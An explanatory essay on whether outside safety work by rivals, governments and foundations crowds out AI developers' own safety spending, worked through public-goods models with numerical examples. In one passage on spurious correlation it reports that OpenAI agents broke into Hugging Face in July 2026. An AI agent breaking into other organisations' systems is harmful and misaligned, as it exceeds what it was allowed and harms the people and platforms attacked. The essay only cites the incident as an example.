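# Do rivals, governments and philanthropy crowd out AI developers' own safety effort?

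## What does it mean to crowd out a developer's safety effort?

Crowding out, a term from public economics, happens when someone new starts paying for a thing and the people who already paid for it cut back in response. Economists have studied it mostly in charity, where a government grant to a food bank may lead the food bank's donors to give less. The same could happen with AI safety. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), pay for a good deal of safety work themselves. Governments, foundations, independent testers and rival companies do safety work too. If a developer does less because these others do more, total safety work grows by less than the others added.

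Suppose a foundation pays a university team to find a way of training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests even when the user disguises them. A developer was about to assign six researchers to the same problem in its own chatbot for a year. The team publishes a method that works, so the developer adopts it and cancels its project. The chatbot would have become safer without the grant, perhaps some months later, so the grant's main effect is to free the six researchers' pay for other uses.

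GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, describes a parallel case in *The fungibility question*. A donor gives $10 million for childhood vaccination in a country whose government would otherwise have paid for it. The children get their vaccines either way, so the gift in effect pays for a lower-priority programme that the government can now afford.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* guesses that when an outsider does a safety project an AI company would otherwise have funded, the company spends most of the saving on capabilities and little on the next safety project. The essay assumes that companies pay for safety because it protects their brand and prevents harms that bring lawsuits or regulation. They add to the safety budget until another dollar there would earn no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable, so any safety project still unfunded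 at that point earns less than capabilities do. This is a deduction from a simplified model of a company that cares only about commercial return. The essay acknowledges that some companies may spend on safety for other reasons, and that the argument is much weaker for work that would help prevent human extinction but earns a company little.

### The crowd-out rate

Outside safety work is safety work that a given developer does not pay for. Crowding out happens when outside work causes the developer's own safety effort to fall, and crowding in happens when it causes that effort to rise. The crowd-out rate is how much the developer's own effort falls for each unit of outside work. If outsiders add 10 researcher-years of work and the developer responds by doing 6 fewer, the rate is 0.6 and the total rises by only 4. In general, when outsiders add an amount A and the rate is c, the total rises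 by (1 − c) × A.

At a rate of 1, the total stays the same, which IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* calls perfect crowding out. The rate can also exceed 1. If a developer did 12 fewer researcher-years in response to the 10 done outside, the rate would be 1.2 and the total would fall by 2. If it did 3 more, perhaps because its own staff could build on the outside results, the rate would be −0.3 and the total would rise by 13.

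Outside work crowds out a developer's safety effort when the developer does less than it otherwise would have. Last year's budget is a poor guide to what it would have done. Suppose a developer has 20 safety researchers and plans to have 30 next year. Outsiders then add 10 researchers of their own, and in response the developer stops hiring at 24. Outside work has crowded out 6 researchers, even though the developer's safety team has grown by a fifth.

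It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that outside spending attracted a developer's own spending when something else raised both. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, gives the example of a natural disaster, after which donors and the government both want to send the Red Cross more money. Gifts and grants rise together, so the grants seem to have attracted the gifts. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* credits that incident with giving companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. If foundations and governments also spend more after such an incident, we can't tell from the two increases whether either caused the other.

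### Why safety looks like a public good

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that the definition has little to do with who supplies the good, so a private company can supply one, just as a state can.

Public goods encourage free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that if others produce the good, I get it without contributing, and if they don't, my contribution won't be enough to produce it, so either way I do better to keep my money. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that AI safety has this problem because its benefits spread to everyone while the company that provides it pays the costs. The people at risk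 are often not the company's customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of victims of fake intimate images, who suffer harm that never appears in the accounts of the company whose system made the images.

Safety research has large upfront costs, and its results spill over to competitors, who can copy an algorithm more easily than a factory (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). A company that pays for exploratory research therefore gets only part of the benefit, and Trout strongly suspects that the industry does too little of this research.

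Developers might do too little safety work for these reasons, but they plainly do some, partly because there are only a few of them. Free riding makes the most sense among millions of people, where one contribution changes nothing, and a large AI company can hardly believe that of its own safety work. Much safety work is also good for business. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, name reputation, regulation and usefulness as commercial motives for it. Their example of usefulness is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models towards answers that human raters prefer, which began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Trout similarly argues that a company will win customers if it eliminates hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, but sees no such reward for preventing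 rare catastrophes.

Outsiders can only crowd out work that the developer would otherwise have done. A foundation that pays for a new technique like training on human feedback runs a high risk of displacing a company's own project. It may displace nothing if it pays for research into a catastrophe that no customer asks about.

### Research, precaution and restraint

"Safety effort" covers activities that are public to very different degrees, and a developer may well cut one of them and not another.

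Once someone publishes a safety research result, any number of developers can use it without having to rediscover it. Blomquist and colleagues class such breakthroughs as "best-shot" goods, where one success can serve everyone. This makes research the easiest kind of safety effort for outsiders to replace. A published result can also draw in more effort, since it may make the next experiment cheaper or more promising. But research uses scarce computing power and specialists, and its results are not always made public. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep its findings to itself, including that a rival could use them to build a better product or an attacker could learn how to get round a safeguard.

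Precaution is what a developer does to make its own models safer, such as testing them, adding safeguards and securing them against theft. Most of it protects only that company's products. If Anthropic tightens its security, for example, OpenAI's models are no harder to steal. But preventing an accident benefits everyone, including competitors. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, and plant owners came to see that one company's mistakes could hurt them all. Trout expects AI developers to be in the same position. Their shared reputation is a public good among them, so a careless company can free-ride on its rivals' higher standards.

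Other people's safety effort can crowd out a developer's own when it reduces how much the developer must do to reach the same level of safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that provides a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Both the provider and the firms can gather data to train the model to behave safely. The effective amount of data for a given firm is k + (n + 1)^ρ, where k is what the firm gathers, n is what the provider gathers, and the exponent ρ discounts the provider's data because a firm's own data fit its task better. Because the two terms are added, a firm needs less of its own data when the provider gathers more. Tsoy also finds that the provider may do too little safety training, because it benefits every firm but the provider does not capture its full value. The model covers everyday errors, such as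 a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophes.

Restraint means delaying, limiting or forgoing the training or release of a model because of its risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes putting resources into a public good from holding back one's own harmful conduct, as a factory does when it limits pollution. Restraint belongs to the second category. A developer that holds back gives up sales and its lead over competitors. A foundation can't hold back a model on a developer's behalf. A rival can hold back its own model, which could either speed up or slow down the developer's release. The rival's restraint leaves customers for the developer to win, but it also eases the pressure to hurry.

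### Where outside safety work comes from

Rival developers publish safety research, take precautions that protect the whole industry's reputation, and sometimes hold back a model. They also compete for the same customers, so their safety effort changes the market in which a developer chooses its own safety effort.

Governments test models, make rules and pay for research, and they are the only outsiders that can compel a developer to do more. In July 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, launched the Alignment Project to fund outside researchers around the world who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Independent evaluators also test models, and their work, like government testing, overlaps mainly with developers' own precaution.

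Philanthropic funders mostly support research. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, describes its biggest AI safety grant so far in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The money went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research outside the companies. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), Resolution says it aims to put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the frontier labs.

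### What crowding out is not

A developer can offset the benefit of outside safety work without cutting its own safety budget. The developer in the opening case might keep its six researchers on safety and adopt the foundation's method as well, then decide that the chatbot is now safe enough to go on sale three months early. This is called risk compensation, which means taking more risk because something has become safer. The crowd-out rate would be zero, but the public might be hardly better off.

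A safety budget can also shrink for reasons unrelated to outsiders. Trout notes that many AI developers are startups running at enormous losses. A startup that fails to raise its next funding round will cut safety along with much else, and would do so even if no foundation had ever taken an interest in AI.

Staff moves are harder to interpret. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, and Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to consider higher salaries to compete for talent. When a safety researcher leaves a developer for such a group, the move is crowding out only if the developer leaves the post empty because someone outside now does the work. If the developer still wants as much safety work as before and is looking for a replacement, it has only lost a scarce employee. In both cases the developer's headcount falls by one and the outside headcount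 rises by one, so headcounts alone give a crowd-out rate of exactly 1.

### What is at stake for each party

A funder's net contribution is the amount it gives minus the amount it displaces. At a crowding-out rate of 0.6, a foundation that pays for 10 researcher-years of safety work adds only 4, because the developer cuts 6 of its own. If the developer spends the savings on different safety work, that work also counts toward the foundation's contribution. If it spends them on releasing a more powerful model sooner, even 4 overstates the grant's benefit.

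The same accounting applies when a gift attracts money. In an example from GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018), a charity buys pills, the government pays to distribute them, and the programme saves 1,000 lives. The government would have saved 250 lives if it had spent its share elsewhere, so GiveWell credits the charity with saving 750.

These corrections can be large. For a programme of preventive malaria drugs, GiveWell puts the chance that another big funder would step in at 65% in Togo and 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria. Partly for that reason, it rates the programme at about 11 times the value of cash transfers in Togo and about 30 times in Sokoto. Its staff admit these probabilities are subjective guesses, though they have sometimes checked whether programmes that GiveWell turned down found money elsewhere. Funders of AI safety could similarly check whether developers later did the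 research that the funders had declined to support. Delaney and colleagues warn that those who ignore what companies are likely to do may waste money duplicating it.

Crowding out is a concern whenever a government decides whether to test AI models itself or require developers to do it. If the government's tests only replace the developers' own, taxpayers are paying for work the companies would have funded. Blomquist and colleagues raise a related concern about describing safety as a public good. Companies may invest less in safety if they expect to bear the cost of advances they will share, and talk of collective responsibility may obscure the particular responsibility of the few firms that build the systems.

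Free safety research saves a developer money, although its competitors get the same research for free. Only the developer knows what safety work it would have done anyway, and it has little reason to tell a foundation that is offering to pay.

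## Why might developers cut exactly as much as others add?

Economists have a theorem under which the crowd-out rate is exactly 1. Warr (1983) proved in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* that when several people all pay towards the same public good, moving income from one of them to another doesn't change the total they give. Earlier writers had assumed that the total would change, because some people give away more of an extra dollar than others do. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) then worked out in *On the private provision of public goods* what happens when a transfer is large enough to change who gives, and how far government spending on a public good crowds out private gifts.

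The theorem is known as the neutrality result. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists its surprising implications. One is that if a government taxes the people who give to a public good and spends the money on that same good, their gifts fall by the full amount of the tax. Neither paper is about AI, but developers that each pay for some safety research and all benefit from the total are in much the same position as donors.

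### The model

Each actor has wealth w. It contributes g to the public good and keeps the rest, x, for private use. For a developer, private use means any other use of the money, such as training more capable models or paying shareholders. G is the total of all actors' contributions.

An actor cares about its own x and about G. The model works the same way whether a developer cares about G because a disaster would ruin its business or because its founders would hate to see one happen. But it assumes that the developer gets nothing extra from paying for the safety work itself, so a dollar from a rival is as good as a dollar of its own.

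Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, reduce the 1986 model to four assumptions:

- An actor that becomes richer wants more of the public good and more private use. Economists call goods like this normal.
- Whatever an actor doesn't give, it keeps, so x + g = w. It can't give less than zero.
- G is the plain sum of the contributions. A dollar buys the same amount of safety whoever spends it.
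- Everyone chooses at the same time and takes the others' contributions as given.

The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor wants to change its contribution given what the others contribute.

The 1986 model's results can hold even if safety research doesn't progress in proportion to the money spent on it. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, an exposition of the model, Ley (1996) points out that the results hold under diminishing returns if all the money goes into a single production process. They fail if each contributor has its own way of turning money into the public good, because then it matters who pays.

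### Three developers

Suppose there are three developers, A, B and C, and each has 100 to spend. (All amounts in this example are in millions of dollars.) Each developer wants to make

0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln G

as large as possible, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithms mean that each further dollar is worth less than the one before. I have made up the weights 0.9 and 0.1 to keep the arithmetic simple, and with them a developer that was the only one paying for safety would spend a tenth of its money on it.

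Write S for what the other developers give. A developer keeps adding to its contribution until another dollar would do it equally good service in private use:

0.9 / (w − g) = 0.1 / (g + S)

Rearranging gives the developer's best response, the contribution that serves it best given what the others do:

g = 0.1w − 0.9S

With w = 100, a developer gives 10 when the others give nothing, and cuts 90 cents for every dollar they give until its own contribution reaches zero. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes, because more from one actor makes another want to give less.

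The three developers are identical, so in equilibrium each gives the same amount, g, and the other two together give 2g. Then g = 10 − 1.8g, so each gives 3.57 and keeps 96.43. The total is 10.71, hardly more than the 10 that one developer would give alone.

All three developers would prefer a higher total. If they could sign a binding agreement to contribute equally, they would choose 10 each, for a total of 30. A non-binding agreement would not hold, because when two developers give 20 between them, the third does best to give nothing.

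If 2 is transferred from A to B, A has 98 and B has 102. A's contribution falls from 3.57 to 1.57, B's rises from 3.57 to 5.57, and C's stays at 3.57. The total is still 10.71, and each developer still keeps 96.43 for private use.

### Why the total stays the same

To see why, start from a developer's budget, x + g = w, and add the others' contributions S to both sides. Since g + S is the total, this gives

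x + G = w + S

The developer in effect chooses total safety spending from a budget made up of its own money plus whatever the others give. In the example, that budget is 100 + 7.14 = 107.14. The developer wants a tenth of it, 10.71, to go to safety. The others have already supplied 7.14, so the developer adds 3.57. It can't choose a total below 7.14, because it can't take back what the others gave.

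Suppose A responds to the transfer by giving 2 less, and B by giving 2 more. A has lost 2 of its own money, but the others together give 2 more because B does. A's purse therefore still holds 107.14, so A still wants a total of 10.71, which is the total it gets. B has gained 2, but the others give 2 less, so B's purse hasn't changed either. C has the same wealth as before, and A and B together give the same amount. Nobody wants to change their giving further, so this is an equilibrium.

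The same argument works for any number of contributors. Let contributor i gain an amount tᵢ, which is negative if it loses money, and let the gains and losses add up to zero. If each contributor changes its gift by its own tᵢ, then the gifts of all the others change by −tᵢ, and

(wᵢ + tᵢ) + (Sᵢ − tᵢ) = wᵢ + Sᵢ

Each contributor has as much money left as before. This argument doesn't depend on the logarithms or on the contributors having the same preferences. B could care more about safety than A does, and the result would be the same as long as both were contributing.

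The argument has a gap, because B now has new options. The others give less, so the lowest total B can choose has dropped from 7.14 to 5.14. But B won't want any of these lower totals. It could already have chosen a total somewhat below 10.71 but didn't, and when each further unit of a good is worth less than the last, going lower still only makes B worse off.

A also can't cut more than it was giving. It was giving 3.57, so it can give 2 less but not 5 less. Both Warr and Ley therefore limit the theorem to transfers in which nobody loses more than they were giving.

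This shows that the old total is still an equilibrium after the transfer. No other total is an equilibrium. In the example, each contributor keeps nine times the total for private use (96.43 is nine times 10.71), so it contributes w − 9G, which falls as G rises. If the total were higher, no developer would give more and some would give less, so their contributions couldn't add up to that total. The same reasoning rules out a lower total. It works whenever both goods are normal, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian published a tidier version of their general proof in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* (1992).

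Warr reached the result by adding up everyone's budgets. What a contributor keeps for private use depends only on prices and on the total, which in the example means that each keeps 9G. The three together start with 300 and give G, so

300 − G = 27G

and G = 300/28 = 10.71. Only the sum of 300 appears in the equation, so it can't matter how the developers divide it between them. This proof doesn't carry over directly to two or more public goods, but according to Ley the 1986 paper extends the theorem to that case.

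People in a laboratory come fairly close to this. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment in which income was unexpectedly moved between members of a group. The group's total contribution stayed the same, as Warr's theorem predicts, but individuals adjusted their own contributions by less than the theorem predicts.

The theorem also implies that, when contributors have the same preferences, none of them cares whether an extra dollar goes to itself or to another contributor. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the work that followed the 1986 paper, show that such contributors always end up with equal private consumption, however unequal their wealth. After the transfer from A to B, for example, the developers had 98, 102 and 100, but each kept 96.43 for itself. If any one of them received another 2.8, each would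 keep 0.9 more, and the remaining 0.1 would go to safety.

This is very hard to believe of real AI companies. OpenAI would surely rather receive an investment than have it go to Anthropic, since the two compete for customers and Anthropic would use some of the money to compete harder. In the model, a rival's wealth matters to a developer only because the rival may spend some of it on safety.

### Taxing developers to pay for safety

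Suppose the government taxes each of the three developers 2 and spends the 6 on safety research. Each developer cuts its own contribution from 3.57 to 1.57. The developers now give 4.71 in total and the government adds 6, so total spending is still 10.71 and the crowd-out rate is exactly 1.

The proof is the same as for transfers, with the government counted as one more contributor. A developer's own wealth has fallen to 98, but the others, including the government, now give 9.14, so the purse (the sum of the two) is still 107.14. The government has taken 2 that the developer was going to spend on safety anyway and spent it on safety.

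A high enough tax does raise total safety spending. At 3.57 each, the government pays for all the safety work and the developers pay for none, but the total is still 10.71. At 5 each, the total rises to 15, because the developers have nothing left to cut. A government that raised the money this way would have to spend as much as the developers had been giving altogether before the total increased. Every further dollar would then add a dollar to the total.

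### Money from outside

Developers cut slightly less than others add when the money comes from someone who wasn't giving before. Suppose a foundation puts 6 into safety research and the developers pay no tax. Each of the three developers cuts its contribution from 3.57 to 1.64, so together they cut 5.79. Total funding rises from 10.71 to 10.93, and the crowd-out rate is 0.96. A researcher who looked at only one developer would see it cut 1.93 and might put the rate at 0.32, missing the cuts made by the other two.

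To see why the rate isn't exactly 1, we can reproduce the foundation's gift in two steps. First, the government taxes each developer 2 and spends the 6 on safety, which changes nothing. Then the foundation refunds each developer's 2 in cash. The developers have paid nothing on balance and 6 has gone into safety research, just as with the gift.

In the model, a gift of 6 to safety research therefore does exactly as much for safety as giving the developers 6 with no conditions. Either way, safety spending rises by 0.21 and the developers together keep the other 5.79.

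The budgets give the rate for any number of contributors. Suppose there are n developers with 100 each, and an outsider gives an amount M. The developers' own contributions are then G − M, and they keep 9G each, so

100n − (G − M) = 9nG

Solving for the total gives

G = (100n + M) / (1 + 9n)

Each extra dollar from outside therefore raises the total by 1/(1 + 9n). The rest is crowding out:

crowd-out rate = 9n / (1 + 9n) = 0.9n / (0.1 + 0.9n)

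The crowd-out rate is 0.90 with one contributor, 0.95 with two, 0.96 with three and 0.99 with ten. It rises because each contributor will accept a total that is one dollar higher only if it also keeps nine dollars more for itself. With three contributors, the foundation therefore pays $28 for every $1 of safety work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, because the other $27 goes to the contributors' private use.

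That price depends heavily on the made-up weight of 0.1. If the developers put half of their money into safety, the rate with three contributors would be 0.75, and the foundation would pay $4. So the model predicts nearly full crowding out only when developers would keep most of any extra money for themselves, or when there are many of them.

Public money usually works like the foundation's gift, because most taxpayers don't fund AI safety research. A taxpayer who gives nothing can't give less, so the tax comes out of their private spending. The developers are no poorer, so they respond as they would to a gift. With three developers, the rate is again 0.96.

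Sometimes developers pay part of the tax and the public pays the rest. Lecture notes from an MIT economics course derive the crowd-out rate for a single contributor that pays a share s of the cost. With the weights used here, the rate is 0.9 + 0.1s, which is 1 when the contributor pays everything and 0.9 when outsiders do. For three developers whose combined share is s, the rate is 1 − (1 − s)/28, or 0.98 if they pay half the cost.

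The notes also give a case in which outside money fully crowds out a contributor's own spending, no matter who pays. This happens when the contributor would spend none of an extra dollar on the public good. A developer might be in this position if it has settled on the safety budget it thinks it needs and would spend any extra money on computer chips.

Paying $28 for $1 of safety work could still be worth it if the work protects enough people. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler in which people who give nothing to a public good can all gain by handing money to someone who does. Suppose one person out of three pays for the good and the other two hand that person $1 each. The contributor is $2 richer and gives somewhat more. If each of the other two values the increase at more than $1, everyone is better off. This gets easier as the number of non-contributors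 grows, since each can pay very little while all of them enjoy the result. However, they have to act together, which taxes are a way to arrange.

### When a developer commits to doing more

Outside safety work can also come from a rival. Suppose A makes a binding promise to give 9.57 rather than 3.57, an increase of 6. B and C respond as they would if the 6 came from a foundation. Because only two developers are left to respond, the two-contributor rate of 0.95 applies, and together they cut about 5.7. The total rises only to 11.03. A is left with 90.43 for private use, while B and C have 99.27 each.

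If A had the preferences in the model, it wouldn't make this promise and would rather promise to do less. Varian's *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* studies contributors who choose one after another. As Ley explains the main result for two people, the first to choose never gives more than they would if both chose at the same time, and the total is never higher either.

In the example, A's best move is to commit to giving nothing. B and C then each raise their contributions from 3.57 to 5.26. A saves 3.57, and total safety contributions fall by only 0.19, to 10.53.

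If AI companies thought this way, they would try to convince their rivals that they did not intend to pay for safety. In practice, companies are often keen to advertise their safety work, because it can be good for business in ways the model leaves out.

### Large gifts and large transfers

The developers can't cut their contributions below zero. Each gives nothing once the others' contributions reach 11.11, because 0.9 × 11.11 is 10, the amount it would have given alone. If a foundation gives 11.11, all three developers therefore give nothing, and anything the foundation gives beyond that adds to the total in full.

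| Outside gift | Developers give | Total | Share of the gift offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 10.71 | – |
| 6 | 4.93 | 10.93 | 0.96 |
| 11.11 | 0 | 11.11 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.21 |

The first 11.11 of outside funding adds only 0.40 of safety, while the next 11.11 adds the full 11.11. The rate at which developers cut back in response to small grants therefore doesn't apply to a programme several times the size of their own spending. Nor does it apply to research that no developer is paying for, where even the first dollar adds a full dollar.

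The theorem also fails for large transfers between developers, for the same reason. Suppose A loses 5 to B. A was contributing only 3.57 to safety, so it stops contributing and cuts its private spending by the other 1.43. The first 3.57 of the transfer has no effect on total safety spending. The remaining 1.43 acts like outside money for B and C, who put a nineteenth of it into safety, the share for two contributors. The total rises from 10.71 to 10.79.

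Moving the 5 back would make the developers equally rich but lower the total again. Making incomes more equal can reduce the supply of a public good because it can move money from people who give to people who don't. Andreoni and Kanbur include this among the surprises of the 1986 paper.

A small difference in how much developers care about safety can turn a contributor into a non-contributor. Suppose A cares slightly more than the others, with a weight of 0.12 on G instead of 0.10. A then gives 12, and B and C give nothing. B and C have no contributions to cut, so a tax on them now works like money from outside. If the government taxes each of them 2 and spends the 4 on safety, A cuts its contribution by 3.52 and the total rises from 12 to 12.48.

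Small differences in wealth have the same effect. If all three had the original weights but C had 94 instead of 100, C would give nothing. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) proved that as the number of people in the model grows, the fraction who give shrinks to zero. He took this as evidence that the model describes charity poorly, because a great many people give to charity.

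Frontier developers are few enough that several of them could contribute even in this model, but only if they were very similar. Real developers differ in wealth by far more than 6% and disagree about how dangerous AI is, yet several of them pay for safety research. Some of them must have reasons to pay for it that are unrelated to the total amount of safety research.

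## When does the prediction of full crowding out fail?

The neutrality result holds only if a developer values a rival's dollar of safety work as highly as its own. It also assumes that outside money doesn't change the price of safety work, that developers know what others are contributing, and that everyone's contributions simply add up. All of these assumptions probably fail to some degree for AI developers. Some of these failures lower the crowd-out rate to zero or below, but others raise it above 1.

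### Sales, reputation and liability

People give to charity for many reasons besides wanting the charity to have more money. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, mentions social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the "warm glow" of giving. He calls donors with such motives impure altruists, and concludes that government grants only partly displace their gifts. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, describe an experiment by Crumpler and Grossman in which each dollar a subject gave to a charity reduced the experimenter's gift to it by a dollar. 57% of the subjects gave even though their gifts couldn't increase the total the charity received.

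A developer's equivalent of the warm glow is the private return on safety work, the part of the benefit that goes only to the developer doing it, such as more sales, a better reputation or lower damages in court.

To see how much this matters, take the three developers from the previous section, each with 100 to spend and a weight of 0.1 on total safety spending. Now split that weight equally between the total, G, and the developer's own contribution, g, so that each developer makes

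0.9 ln x + 0.05 ln G + 0.05 ln g

as large as possible. Each gives 6.90 instead of 3.57, since a developer can't free-ride on its rivals for the private return. If a foundation then adds 6, each developer cuts its contribution by only 0.38. Together they offset 1.14 of the 6, so the crowd-out rate is 0.19, compared with 0.96 when they had no private return.

The crowd-out rate falls further as the foundation gives more. Outside money makes another dollar of total safety spending less valuable but does not change the private return, so no developer gives less than 5.26. The developers offset only 7% of a gift of 50. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, stress that an impure altruist's crowd-out rate depends on how much others already give. A rate measured when outside funding was small could therefore overstate crowding out when outside funding is large.

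Which developer has the money also starts to matter. Andreoni finds that total giving rises when money moves from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones. Suppose A does safety work only because it is good for sales, and B does it only because it wants the total to be higher. If each has 100 and puts a weight of 0.1 on safety, A spends 10 on it and B spends 1. Moving 1 from A to B raises the total from 11 to 11.09, because A cuts its safety spending by 0.10 and B raises its own by 0.19.

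A developer's private return from safety work protects against crowding out only if outside work can't supply the same return. Good press for having a safety team is one such return, because a company has to have the team to get it. But a customer who wants a chatbot that doesn't make things up will be just as happy if the training method came from a university. Liability is similar, since a developer expects to pay less in damages when accidents become rarer, even if someone else's work made them rarer.

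The firms in Tsoy's supply-chain model have purely private reasons to invest in safety, since they bear the cost when their provider's language model misbehaves. They still gather one fewer safety training data point for each one the provider supplies. Each firm wants a total of k_m data points, the amount at which gathering one more would cost as much as it saved in accidents. This total is higher when accidents are expensive and data are cheap. The firm gathers whatever part of it the provider hasn't supplied.

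Say k_m is 50. If the provider's data are worth 30 to a firm, the firm gathers 20 of its own, and if they are worth 40, it gathers 10. Either way it ends up with 50, so the crowd-out rate is exactly 1. If the provider's data are worth 60, the firm gathers none and has 60. Firms therefore invest less when their provider invests more, but the total never falls. A rule forcing the provider to do more safety training would not change the total until the provider's data alone were worth more than 50.

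Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The frontier developer in this model is the provider, so its customers are the ones who cut back. A developer might cut back in the same way if outsiders gave it something that made its own products safer, such as a set of training data.

### Matches and subsidies

Outside money has a different effect when its amount depends on what the developer spends. If a foundation adds m dollars to every dollar a developer puts into safety, a dollar of safety work costs the developer 1/(1 + m) of a dollar, or 50 cents when the match is dollar for dollar.

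If the developers have the original preferences, with no private return, and a foundation matches all three dollar for dollar without limit, they still give 3.57 each. The foundation pays 10.71 and the total doubles to 21.43. An unconditional gift of 10.71 would have raised the total only from 10.71 to 11.10. The match makes safety work cheaper for the developers, which encourages them to spend more, but it also adds to the total, which encourages them to spend less. With these preferences the two effects cancel exactly, so the crowd-out rate is zero. Developers more sensitive to price would increase their own spending.

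A capped match may add no more to total giving than an unconditional gift. If the foundation matches only the first 5, the developers give 5.89, which uses up the match, and the total is 10.89. An unconditional gift of 5 would have produced the same total, because the last dollar a developer gives is unmatched in both cases. Andreoni and Payne add that charities often carry an unused match over to their next appeal, so donors have little reason to believe that the money depends on their giving. A foundation that plans to spend its whole AI safety budget regardless of what developers give will have trouble offering a credible match.

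A government can raise total safety spending even if all the money comes from the developers. Suppose it refunds half of what each developer spends on safety and covers the cost by taxing the three developers equally. A developer that spends another dollar gets 50 cents back and pays about 17 cents more tax, so the dollar costs it about 67 cents, and its two rivals pay the other 33 cents through their taxes. Each developer then spends 5.26 instead of 3.57, and the total rises from 10.71 to 15.79, even though each pays as much tax as it receives in refunds. As the refund approaches 100%, the total approaches 30, which is what the developers would choose under a binding agreement.

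Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, prove that a higher subsidy raises the total under this kind of scheme if people want more of both the public good and private consumption when they get richer. Developers could also match one another's spending without the government. Faias and colleagues cite a proof that small matching grants leave everyone better off if everyone is already contributing.

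Subsidies don't raise total safety spending when they come out of money that the government would have spent on safety anyway. In an older model by Andreoni, the government collects a fixed tax, pays the subsidy out of it and spends the remainder on the public good. With a 20% subsidy, a developer that spends another dollar on safety pays only 80 cents. But the government has 20 cents less for its own safety programme, so total safety spending also rises by only 80 cents. The developer is still paying a dollar for each additional dollar of safety work, so the subsidy has no effect. The same is true of a foundation that splits a fixed budget between subsidies for developers and grants of its own.

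Andreoni and Bergstrom also examine a model by Douglas Bernheim in which the government taxes earnings to pay for a public good. People work as much as before and reduce their gifts by the amount of the tax, although one would expect the tax to make them work less. This happens because they decide how much to work before they decide how much to give, and they know where the tax will go. The closest equivalent in AI would be a levy on computing power that paid for safety research. By the same logic, developers would buy as much computing power as before and cut their own spending on safety research by the amount of the levy. Both of these neutral results hold only while nobody pays more tax than they would have given voluntarily.

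Andreoni and Bergstrom think that a government can find a subsidy that increases the supply of a public good. They are less sure this holds when contributors deal with each other repeatedly, because each may learn to expect the others to offset whatever it does. A few AI companies that watch each other closely fit that description better than the donors to a large charity do.

The effect of a subsidy can also depend on who receives it. In Tsoy's model, a subsidy to the downstream firms raises total safety investment as long as they are gathering their own data. A subsidy to the provider raises the total only once those firms have stopped gathering data.

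Outsiders can make safety work more expensive as well as cheaper. The neutrality result assumes that contributors ignore their own effect on prices, and *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the result can fail when they don't. In AI, researchers' pay is the price most likely to change. If a new institute hires ten experienced safety researchers and it takes years to train more, pay will rise. Developers with unchanged safety budgets can then afford fewer researchers, so their safety effort falls even though they want as much of it as before.

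### What others can't see

AI companies don't publish everything they spend on safety, and a funder may not know how much a company could afford or how efficiently it would do the work. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* adds this kind of uncertainty to the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian. When only the contributors themselves know their incomes, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

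The average rate might be lower if a developer's income varies. Suppose it has 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, and the others always give 8. With the original preferences, the developer gives 2.8 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. If a foundation adds 1, the developer cuts 0.9 in a good year but has nothing to cut in a bad year. When good and bad years are equally likely, the average rate is 0.45, but the rate in any one year is either 0.9 or 0. A funder that can't see the developer's finances doesn't know whether the developer will cut its own contribution by nearly as much as the funder adds or not at all.

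### Weakest links and best shots

So far we have assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that some public goods depend instead on the smallest contribution, and others on the largest.

Security against theft can be a weakest-link good. If two developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief will target the one that is easier to steal, so extra security at the better-protected developer protects nobody. With the preferences used above, each developer will match the other's security spending up to 10. If both are spending 4 and one raises its spending to 6, the other does too, so the crowd-out rate is −1.

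Moving to a higher level of effort is harder with three developers. If all three are at 4 and one moves to 6, neither of the others gains by following alone, because the third would still be at 4. All three could therefore stay at 4 indefinitely, even though they would all prefer 10. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies weakest-link goods whose contributors don't know each other's costs. It also finds that several outcomes are possible and that even the best is inefficient.

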